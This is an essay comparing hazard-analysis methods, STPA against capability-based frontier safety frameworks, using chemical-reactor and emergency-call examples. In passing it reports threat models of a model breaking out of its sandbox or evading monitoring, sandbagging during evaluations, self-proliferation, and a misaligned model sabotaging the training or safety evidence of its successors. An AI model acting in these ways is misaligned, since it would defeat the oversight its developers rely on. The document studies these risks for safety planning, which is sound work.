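# Starting AI hazard analysis from unacceptable losses instead of dangerous capabilities

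## What a hazard analysis is and where it can start

In safety engineering, hazard analysis means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Traditional Hazard Analysis* define it as "investigating an accident before it happens". Engineers do it for aircraft, nuclear plants, chemical works and medical devices, preferably while the design can still change. The analysis produces a list of dangerous conditions and the ways each could arise.

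A hazard analysis can start from outcomes nobody will accept, such as deaths, and work back to what could produce them. It can also start from what the system contains or can do, and work forward to harm. Companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly work forward, listing dangerous abilities and testing for each, but many safety engineers recommend working back. People disagree about whether the choice changes what the analyst finds.

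### Losses, hazards and the system boundary

The definitions here come from the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), two MIT engineers. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the best-known method that starts from losses. One of its standard teaching examples is a chemical reactor, which Thomas works through with students in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*. A toxic catalyst flows into a vessel, where the reaction produces heat and pressure. Water and a condenser carry the heat away. A computer opens and closes the catalyst valve and the water valve, and a human operator tells it when to start and stop.

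A **loss** is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable because it deprives them of something they value. Thomas names two for the reactor: people die from toxic exposure, and the plant's owners lose money. Neither includes a cause. "The operator makes a mistake" would not qualify as a loss because it already blames someone. The financial loss matters because never opening the catalyst valve would guarantee that the catalyst hurts no one, but the plant would produce nothing.

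A **hazard** is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The reactor's two hazards are that it releases toxic chemical and that it cannot produce the chemical it exists to make. A release is a hazard even if the wind carries it over empty fields, because on another day the wind could blow towards the town. Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard has to be a state worth preventing altogether. "Catalyst in the reactor" is therefore not a hazard, even though every release requires it, because the plant cannot run without catalyst. "Water valve stuck" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, because it describes one part and not the whole system.

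Analysts separate hazards from losses because designers control only some of what leads to a loss. The reactor's designers can do a good deal about whether the vessel vents, but they can't control the wind. The **system boundary** is the line between what the analyst treats as the system and what the analyst treats as its surroundings, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around whatever the designers have some control over. The analyst chooses where to draw it, and one who draws it tightly around the vessel and its pipes will leave out the manager who cut the maintenance budget.

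The definition of **risk** is less settled. Most people in the field mean some combination of how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, instead defines it by how well the controls on a system can enforce its safety constraints. Under the usual definition, an analyst of the reactor estimates how often it will release chemical and how many people that would kill. Under Leveson's, the analyst examines how reliably the computer, the operator and the managers above them can keep water flowing whenever catalyst is flowing. The usual definition suits a corroding valve with a long service record, but it suits a computer program rather badly because there is seldom any data for estimating the chance that the program's instructions are wrong.

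### Starting from the valves

An analyst can start with the reactor's parts. The standard method for this is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which began as a procedure for weapons systems in 1949. The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces the effects of each failure up to the whole plant. For example, dirt or corrosion can make the water valve stick closed. Then no cooling water reaches the condenser, heat and pressure build up, and a toxic release may follow. If the catalyst valve sticks closed, the reaction never starts and the plant loses a day's output. A variant called FMECA adds a severity and a probability for each failure, so that engineers know which to deal with first.

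The method examines parts thoroughly and is good at finding any single part whose failure would be disastrous. It is also slow, because the analyst gives a failure that hurts nobody the same attention as one that could kill. The worksheets can run to thousands of pages, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's slides. Because the analyst considers failures one at a time, the method can miss a release that requires two failures together.

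Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, out of concern about an accidental launch (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). The analyst writes the event at the top of a page and adds below it the failures that could combine to cause it, joining them with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough.

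For the reactor, the top event would be a toxic release. If the designers have added an automatic shut-off that stops the catalyst when cooling is lost, a release requires that cooling stops AND the shut-off fails. Cooling stops if the water valve sticks closed OR the pump breaks down OR the condenser blocks. This gives three pairs of failures, called minimal cut sets, that are each enough to cause a release. Every pair includes the shut-off, so it is the part to worry about most.

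If the failures are independent, the tree also yields a number. Give each of the four a chance of 1 in 1,000 during any one run of the reactor. The chance of a release is then

0.001 × (1 − 0.999³) ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million. The independence assumption does a lot of work here. If a single power cut would both stop the pump and disable the shut-off, a release is at least as likely as a power cut, and the three in a million is worthless.

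### Starting from the deaths

A fault tree already starts from something close to a loss. An analyst using STPA starts from the deaths themselves, then follows different steps from there. The analyst names the hazards, maps who or what controls each part of the plant, looks for commands that would be unsafe, and asks why anyone or anything might give them.

For the reactor, most of the interest is in the commands. Thomas's table of unsafe ones includes these:

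- The computer opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open.
- The computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open.
- The computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open.
- The computer opens the water valve more than a set number of seconds after the catalyst valve.

Each of these can be restated as a requirement that a programmer can use. For example, the computer must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. None of these events requires a broken valve, since a working valve may correctly carry out a command that is unsafe at that moment.

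*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) describes such an accident at a batch reactor in England with a similar design. The reactor's computer had instructions to respond to any fault signal by sounding an alarm and leaving every control where it was. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and, as instructed, held the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

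Leveson and Stephanopoulos count no component failures in this accident. The gearbox's low oil could be called a fault, but the reactor overheated because the computer followed its rule to leave the controls alone, as written. An FMEA analyst might have found the problem by tracing the low-oil signal through the computer's instructions at each stage of a batch until reaching the one stage where it mattered, though probably few would. The table of commands brings the analyst there sooner, because one of its rows is "does not open the water valve" and the next step is to find out why that might happen.

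### Two choices that look like one

The two analysts differ in more than their starting points, so we can't yet conclude that starting from the deaths finds the English accident and starting from the valves misses it.

Hazard analysis methods also differ in their accident model, the analyst's general account of how accidents happen. In one model, accidents are chains of failures in which a part breaks, which causes something else to go wrong, and so on until somebody is hurt. In the other, accidents come from inadequate control, which includes broken parts but also working parts that together do the wrong thing. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that the accident model limits the methods built on it. If analysts can record only departures from what the designers specified, their analysis will never include dangerous behaviour that the designers did specify.

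Fault trees show that where an analysis starts and what it looks for are separate choices. Someone drawing a tree for the English reactor would start in the right place, with the toxic release, and would soon arrive at "not enough cooling". Beneath that they would put failures of the valve, pump and condenser, and perhaps a box marked "software fails", although the software did not fail. Leveson (2012) favours top-down search, but writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that even top-down methods are inadequate if they concentrate on component failure.

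STPA combines backward and forward search. It starts from losses, but the analyst later takes a forward step by going through the computer's commands one at a time and asking when each would lead to a hazard. An analyst could also skip the losses, start from the list of commands, and still treat accidents as problems of control, though none of the three methods described here works quite like that.

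When STPA finds a danger that an FMEA missed, either its starting point or its accident model could be responsible. Comparing STPA with a fault tree mostly tests the accident model, since both analyses start near the loss. Comparing an FMEA with a fault tree comes closest to isolating the starting point, since both look for failures. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's slides, the fault tree wastes less effort and catches combinations of failures. Neither advantage would have prevented the accident at the English reactor.

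### What kind of thing a capability is

A **frontier AI model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write, reason and program, and it can operate other software when connected to it. A **dangerous capability** is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, whether a person misuses it or the model acts without anyone intending the result. Examples include finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems and guiding a novice through producing a pathogen.

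A list of such capabilities resembles a list of component properties. The model is one part of a system that also includes its developer, its users, the tools it can operate and any monitoring. Its capabilities are properties of the model, roughly as toxicity is a property of the catalyst, and testers can measure them before anyone puts the model to use. Safety depends on the whole system. Catalyst sealed in a drum poisons nobody, and whether it ever will depends on the valves, the computer, the operator and the town. Someone who knows only that the catalyst is toxic still has to work out how it could cause a death.

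Properties can also change after the test. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, when its catalyst reacted with a liquid called ethylbenzene during a restart. Earlier tests had shown that the two did not react. Leveson recounts that the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again.

Capability lists differ from FMEA because a capability is not a failure. An engineer says a component has failed when it does not perform its intended function, but a model that finds a hole in a bank's software is doing what the bank's own security staff would want from it. An FMEA applied literally to that model would list the ways it might not find the hole. The standard complaint against FMEA is that it leaves out accidents in which everything works as intended. That complaint does not apply to capability lists, because they focus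 on cases in which the model works.

The reactor's computer may be a better comparison than the catalyst. It can open or close each of two valves, which gives it four capabilities. The plant needs all four, and each is dangerous only in some circumstances. An analyst who started from these capabilities and thought hard about the circumstances could reconstruct much of Thomas's table. The analyst would be most likely to miss the rows in which the computer does nothing, because "does not open the water valve" is not a capability and so would not be on the list.

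If analysts had unlimited time, it should matter little whether they started from losses or from capabilities, because they would find the same paths between the two. They would disagree only about paths that one of their lists doesn't touch, which are deaths that no listed capability helps to cause and capabilities that lead to a harm nobody had thought to count as a loss. Because real analysts have limited time, they may also disagree about paths that one of them didn't finish tracing. A fair test would give two analysts the same system, boundary, accident model and number of weeks, vary only the list they start from, and compare which hazards, if any, appear in only one analysis.

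## The case for starting from dangerous capabilities

The case for starting from capabilities rests mostly on the fact that a developer can find out what a newly trained model can do, but can't know everything people will do with it.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) is an early argument for starting from dangerous capabilities. It lists nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself outside its developer's control). It also proposes a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it has bad aims of its own. Developers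 who use this rule don't have to predict who would misuse the model or why.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, ties dangerous capabilities to commitments by developers. A tripwire capability is one that could bring a serious risk of catastrophe and so calls for strong, possibly expensive safeguards, such as the ability to coach a non-expert through making and releasing a biological or chemical weapon. The developer must have the safeguards in place if a model has the capability, and can carry on without them until then. People who doubt that such models are coming can readily agree to this, since they don't expect the safeguards ever to be required.

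In September 2023, Anthropic published the first **frontier safety framework**, a developer's public policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that laws in California, New York and the EU build on them.

### How a capability gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a rule that can stop the release of a model with dangerous capabilities. Its premise is that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI gives those capabilities special treatment and leaves the rest to its ordinary safety work. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

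OpenAI adds a capability to its tracked list if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which are partly based on Meta's framework. OpenAI explains some of these criteria better than others, so readers have to infer some of the reasoning.

The risk has to be plausible, which means that OpenAI can describe a causal path, called a **threat model**, from the capability to a severe harm. Without a threat model, testers would not know what to test for, and any capability that sounded dangerous could get onto the list.

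A tracked capability has to be measurable, so testers need an evaluation whose results correspond closely to the potential for harm. A threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger anything. OpenAI keeps nuclear capabilities on a secondary list for further research instead of its tracked list, partly because researchers can't fully study weapons development outside a classified setting.

The harm has to be severe. OpenAI sets a high threshold, defined as a fixed number of deaths or amount of economic damage, so that the largest risks get attention in proportion to their size.

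The harm has to be net new, meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. If someone could cause the same harm using a library and a search engine, withholding the model would protect nobody. OpenAI adds that developers can learn about existing risks from past deployments, but may also need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

Finally, the harm has to be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or nobody can feasibly undo it. OpenAI gives no reason for this test, but it presumably reflects what a developer can do after release. If a harm builds slowly and is reversible, the developer can watch for it and change course, which would not be possible with an epidemic. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, and OpenAI handles it through its usage policies instead.

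These tests use severe harm as a filter. OpenAI's staff take an area of capability and ask whether it could lead to severe harm, whereas a fault tree starts from the harm. A capability that nobody proposes won't be assessed, so OpenAI guards against gaps by consulting academics, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes closer to working backwards from harm. The company studies how a model could cause severe harm in a high-risk domain, then sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in it. But it still chooses the domains first, and several of them are themselves kinds of capability, such as cyberattack, AI research and, since September 2025, manipulation.

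### From threat model to safeguard

Each area on OpenAI's list gets a threat model, a **capability threshold** (a stated level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed), an evaluation and a set of safeguards. Cybersecurity is a good example because OpenAI's models have now crossed both cybersecurity thresholds.

The threat model starts from two limits on attackers today, the scarcity of skilled people and the time attacks take. A model that did the skilled work could greatly increase the volume of familiar kinds of attack, and defenders might not keep up. OpenAI also worries that a model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might break out of the company's own sandbox (the sealed computing environment in which the model runs) or get past its monitoring. OpenAI relies on both safeguards to keep track of every other risk.

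The lower threshold, High, closely matches this threat model. A model reaches it by removing the bottlenecks, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for flaws that attackers could use in practice.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model within the policy's scope, after deciding what scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the strongest settings and best supporting software, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive" with human experts or outside evaluators. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, then reviews the findings and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

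If the model has reached the capability threshold, the staff list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to the harm. For each one, they choose safeguards and decide how well those must perform. They treat misuse by a malicious user separately from harm that a misaligned model causes on its own. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs protection against theft throughout its development. It also needs safeguards against misuse before an outside release and against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The advisory group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

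The upper threshold, Critical, covers capabilities that create an unprecedented way to cause harm, rather than increasing existing risks as High capabilities do. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release it. The 2025 framework has no standard for these safeguards, so as a stopgap it requires a halt to further development until OpenAI has written one.

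Critical remained hypothetical until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach it. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new version should reflect the environments in which models operate as well as their capabilities. The new version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sorts safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the model is public.

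### Anthropic also counts reliance and access

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | When an AI system crosses it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Keep or improve its present protections, such as filters on requests, access controls and security against theft |
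| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Publish what it knows about the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
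| Automated research in key fields | It can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, and publish reports that outsiders review |

Anthropic uses the heading "capability or usage threshold" for its own list, and the misalignment row shows why. It describes a model with only moderate ability, but also requires heavy reliance on the model and extensive access, which depend on how people use it. A model could therefore cross the threshold without retraining if a company gave it more to do, and a tester who examined only the model could not tell whether it had crossed. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their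 safety.

The research threshold is also unusual. For now Anthropic applies it only to AI research, and a model can cross it in either of two ways. One is an ability: the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a consequence: Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of

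3 × 3 = 9.

Two such years multiply to

9 × 9 = 81,

so a single year would have to bring an 81-fold gain. Anyone who expected doubling to mean 18-fold would declare the threshold crossed much too early. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed safety levels

Anthropic's earlier policies set out a sequence of increasingly strict AI Safety Levels. Each level was a set of safeguards that had to be ready before models reached a given capability, and the company committed to pause if they weren't. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed both the sequence of levels and the commitment to pause.

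Anthropic's main justification is about competition and has little to do with hazard analysis. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. It therefore now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic came to think that listing the exact controls for future models was "overly rigid", since it could not say years ahead what would work. Williams and Freund describe another problem with thresholds. Crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company that decided whether a model had crossed it had an incentive to find that it hadn't.

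Judging whether a model had a dangerous capability was also getting harder. In a note of February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as though the model might have reached the threshold.

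Anthropic had revised the list before. The 2023 policy had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. It said it had adopted the threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. The change counts somewhat against the 2023 list, which included an ability before anyone had properly worked out the harm, but it also supports the method, since a short public list is easy to correct.

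Anthropic has replaced the ladder with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and its riskier internal ones, and sets out the threat models, the evidence about abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has kept the thresholds, but at each one it now recommends "a strong argument" that the danger is under control, made in whatever way the developer can best make it. This is close to a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to like it more as they studied it, mainly because Anthropic discloses more in the reports than it did before. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

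Anthropic has since begun to treat the speed of research as a separate question from the safeguards on any one model. In October it set January 15, 2027 as the target date for a framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security could keep up.

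### What a developer gains by testing abilities

The best argument for starting from capabilities is that a developer can measure them before anyone outside the company has used the model. In cybersecurity the tests can be quite direct, since testers can check whether an exploit gets into the target system. In biology OpenAI relies on proxies, so nobody has to build a weapon. Testers ask the model for the sensitive information that a weapon-maker would need at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Developers can't measure a loss in a comparable way. A developer who has written down "thousands of people die in an epidemic" has named the right thing to avoid, but still can't tell whether this month's model has made it more likely.

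These measurements can be wrong, and the most worrying error is an underestimate. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and an attacker with more patience or better software may later succeed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluator METR, lists the intention to avoid underestimating models during testing as one of those elements. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by finding tests that overcome it or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

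Testing for abilities also means the developer doesn't have to foresee every use. An analyst using STPA needs to know which parts of a system control which others. In the chemical reactor, those parts were a computer, an operator and two valves. A general-purpose model may end up in a hospital's records system, a teenager's phone and a power company's control room, and nobody has diagrammed most of those systems when the developer has to decide whether to release the model. But one set of tests covers the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, which could matter in all three places. OpenAI's plausibility test requires one believable path to severe harm, and finding one is far less work than finding them all.

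The developer learns from this only that a model is dangerous. Making it safe requires thinking about its uses, and OpenAI's own procedure returns to them at the safeguard stage, when staff list the ways a particular release could cause harm. OpenAI also reopens its assessment when conditions change enough to undermine it, for example if it decides to let customers retrain the model or to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Shell skipped the equivalent reassessment of its catalyst at Moerdijk.

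The third argument is that inability is strong evidence of safety. A well-chosen capability is one that every route to harm requires, just as every route to a release in the reactor's fault tree had to get past the automatic shut-off. If every route by which a model could help a novice obtain a biological weapon requires it to give competent laboratory advice, and it can't, then all of those routes are blocked, including the ones nobody has thought of. Few other kinds of evidence cover unforeseen routes. A filter on requests, for instance, stops only what its designers built it to recognise.

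How strong the evidence is depends on the test. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 90% of models that have it and never reports it in a model that lacks it. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2%. If sandbagging or clumsy testing cuts the detection rate to 50%, the same result leaves a chance of

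(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%, which is not very reassuring when the harm is an epidemic.

Developers have relied heavily on this argument. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still opens its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

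The argument weakens as models improve, and it no longer holds for cybersecurity at OpenAI. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that this is how a tripwire should work. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements because it no longer had evidence that the model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

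A more basic limit is that showing a system lacks a capability rules out only the harms that require that capability. The computer at the English reactor could do almost nothing, and any test for dangerous capabilities would have found none.

Starting from dangerous capabilities also concentrates scarce effort, which an FMEA spreads evenly over every failure. A developer that tracks three areas can give each one its own specialists, tests and safeguards, though thorough work is slow even then. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full assessment every three months, but the company found that this pushed its teams to run evaluations often when they should have been improving them, so it moved to six months. Safeguards are expensive too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A short list also makes a promise to halt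 more credible, because if a company had 40 thresholds and its models kept crossing them, it would soon stop halting for any of them.

All of this depends on OpenAI's premise that the dangerous capabilities are few, which OpenAI states as a belief without arguing for it. The five tests help decide which of the capabilities under discussion to track, but they can't show whether any have been overlooked. Companies that share the approach also have different lists. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, while Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations from version 3.0 and, as Williams and Freund note, did not explain why. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which is not on OpenAI's tracked list, although OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers what the company calls systemic risk, has tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

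## The case for starting from unacceptable losses

Leveson's case for starting from losses begins with the claim that safety is an **emergent** property, meaning that it depends on how a system's parts affect one another and the people who use them. An engineer can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, but can't determine its safety that way. If Leveson is right, a developer could test an AI model for every dangerous ability, find none, and still not know whether a system that contains the model is safe.

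According to Leveson and Thomas, part-by-part analysis works only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, and independently of the others. The system must also have no feedback loops, and the analyst must be able to consider interactions two at a time. They accept that older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but they think software has made systems too complicated for this kind of analysis.

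### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander is one of their examples. The spacecraft used its engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down the moment it landed. Very sensitive sensors on the legs would signal the landing. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, which was normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers then decided to start the software early to spread the load on the processor. When the legs unfolded, the sensors gave a false signal and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

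In a less severe example from the car ferries of Washington state, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Every car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the rental cars would not start at the other side. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Thomas calls these component interaction accidents. Leveson and Thomas accept that something did fail on Mars, since the requirements were incomplete, and they blame the engineering process. But the legs, the sensors and the software all met their specifications, so testing them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. An analyst who asked what could stop the engines too early would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

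Taken alone, these accidents support Leveson's accident model more than her advice to start from losses. An analyst could instead start from the parts and look for dangerous interactions, but a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, most of them harmless. The same system would have only a short list of losses, and starting from that list gives the analyst a reason to examine some interactions and skip the rest. This is the main link between Leveson's accident model and her advice.

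Because safety can't be achieved one part at a time, Leveson proposes controlling how the parts behave together. If every airline chose its own times and routes, they might all try to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon, which would be dangerous even if every aircraft worked perfectly. Air traffic controllers prevent this by keeping aircraft apart. Leveson also counts interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as controls.

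### Naming the losses

An invented example shows how STPA's four steps would apply to AI. A city uses a general-purpose AI model to rank emergency calls. The model reads a live transcript of each call and scores its urgency from 0 to 100. The city's software puts calls that score 80 or more in a priority queue and the rest in an ordinary queue. Dispatchers take the priority calls first and can move calls between queues.

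The city gets 1,000 calls a day, of which 2% are urgent, and the model ranks 5% of the urgent ones too low. That makes

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1

misranked urgent call a day before any human correction. If dispatchers catch nine out of ten of these, one gets past them every ten days.

The analyst's first step is to name the losses, the hazards and the constraints. Leveson and Thomas suggest asking each group of stakeholders what it values and turning the answers into losses. Callers want to survive and to keep their medical details private, and the city wants an ambulance service that works. This gives three losses:

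- People die or suffer serious injury.
- The city cannot provide an ambulance service.
- Callers' medical details reach people who have no right to see them.

The most important hazard is that an urgent call waits too long. Leveson and Thomas warn against vague wording, so the analyst defines the hazard as an urgent call waiting more than two minutes before a dispatcher acts on it. This wording doesn't mention the model, because a short-staffed night shift could cause the same wait. A full analysis would include other hazards, such as sending so many ambulances to trivial calls that none is free. Leveson and Thomas advise stopping at about seven to ten hazards, so that people can review the list and notice what is missing.

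A **safety constraint** restates the hazard as a condition the system must meet to prevent it. Here, a dispatcher must act on every urgent call within two minutes. If that constraint is violated, a second one requires somebody to find out that the call has waited two minutes and send help. Neither constraint specifies a solution, because an analyst who wrote "buy a better model" at this stage might never consider hiring another dispatcher.

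### Drawing who controls what

In the second step the analyst draws the **control structure**, a map of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Authority runs down the page and feedback runs up it. The city's would look like this, written as a table:

| Who or what | What it directs | What feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The model, through updates and settings | Error logs and the share of test calls in the right queue |
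| Supervisor | The dispatchers, through staffing and rules on overriding the ranking | Average waiting times and complaints |
| Dispatcher | The ambulances, and the queue if a call looks misplaced | The two queues, the calls themselves and reports from crews |
| Model | The order in which dispatchers see calls | The transcript of each call |
| Caller | Nothing, but supplies the words that the model scores | Instructions from the dispatcher |

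Drawing the structure can expose problems before the analyst has looked for any. The vendor can change the model but receives no information about patients. The supervisor sees average waiting times, which hide long delays to individual urgent calls. If one urgent call waits an extra 20 minutes, the average over 1,000 calls rises by only 1.2 seconds.

A line on the drawing means that somebody can give instructions, but Leveson and Thomas stress that it doesn't mean anyone will follow them. With AI, even the direction of authority may be unclear. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes this problem with a Dutch algorithm that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The warning is only information if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the algorithm in effect controls them, even though its code is the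 same. In the city, a supervisor who disciplined dispatchers for overriding the ranking would give the model the same kind of control.

### Asking four questions of every command

The third step is to find **unsafe control actions**, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. For each command, the analyst asks whether a hazard could result if the command is missing, is given, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. The model's main command is to put a call in the priority queue and hold it there until a dispatcher acts.

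| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the command is missing? | The model does not put a call in the priority queue when the caller describes a stroke. |
| What if the model gives it? | The model puts a sprained ankle in the priority queue when urgent calls are already waiting there. |
| What if the timing is wrong? | The model puts a call about a cardiac arrest in the priority queue only when the caller finishes talking, three minutes in. |
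| What if the duration is wrong? | The model drops a call from the priority queue when the caller goes silent, before a dispatcher has acted. |

The last of these is easy to overlook and could be the deadliest, since a caller who goes silent may have collapsed.

Each entry includes the situation that makes the command unsafe. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because engineers would never build in a command that was unsafe in every situation. As with the reactor, each entry becomes a requirement. For example, the model must not drop a silent caller before a dispatcher has acted. The analyst also asks the four questions about the people and organisations. The vendor, for instance, might install an update before the city has tested it, or the supervisor might not call in extra staff during a heatwave.

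Existing safeguards are no reason to leave an entry out. A dispatcher might well notice the stroke call in the ordinary queue, but the analyst still records the misranking because the dispatcher might miss the call on a bad night. Leveson and Thomas also say that the four categories are provably complete. That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that an analyst will think of every case that fits them, such as the silent caller.

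### How a controller gets the wrong picture

The fourth step is to write **loss scenarios**, which explain how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. Sometimes the command is right but nobody carries it out, as when a dispatcher moves a call to the priority queue and a colleague's screen doesn't refresh. When the command itself is unsafe, there are four general explanations: the controller may have broken down, it may follow bad rules, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or it may have a mistaken picture of what it is controlling.

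Leveson calls this picture the **process model**. For a person it is a set of beliefs, and for a computer it is the stored values that the program uses to select its actions. A mistaken picture can make a sensible command disastrous. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots assumed that they had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it hit a motorway embankment. The control system was in effect still treating the aircraft as airborne, while the pilots believed that the reversers were open.

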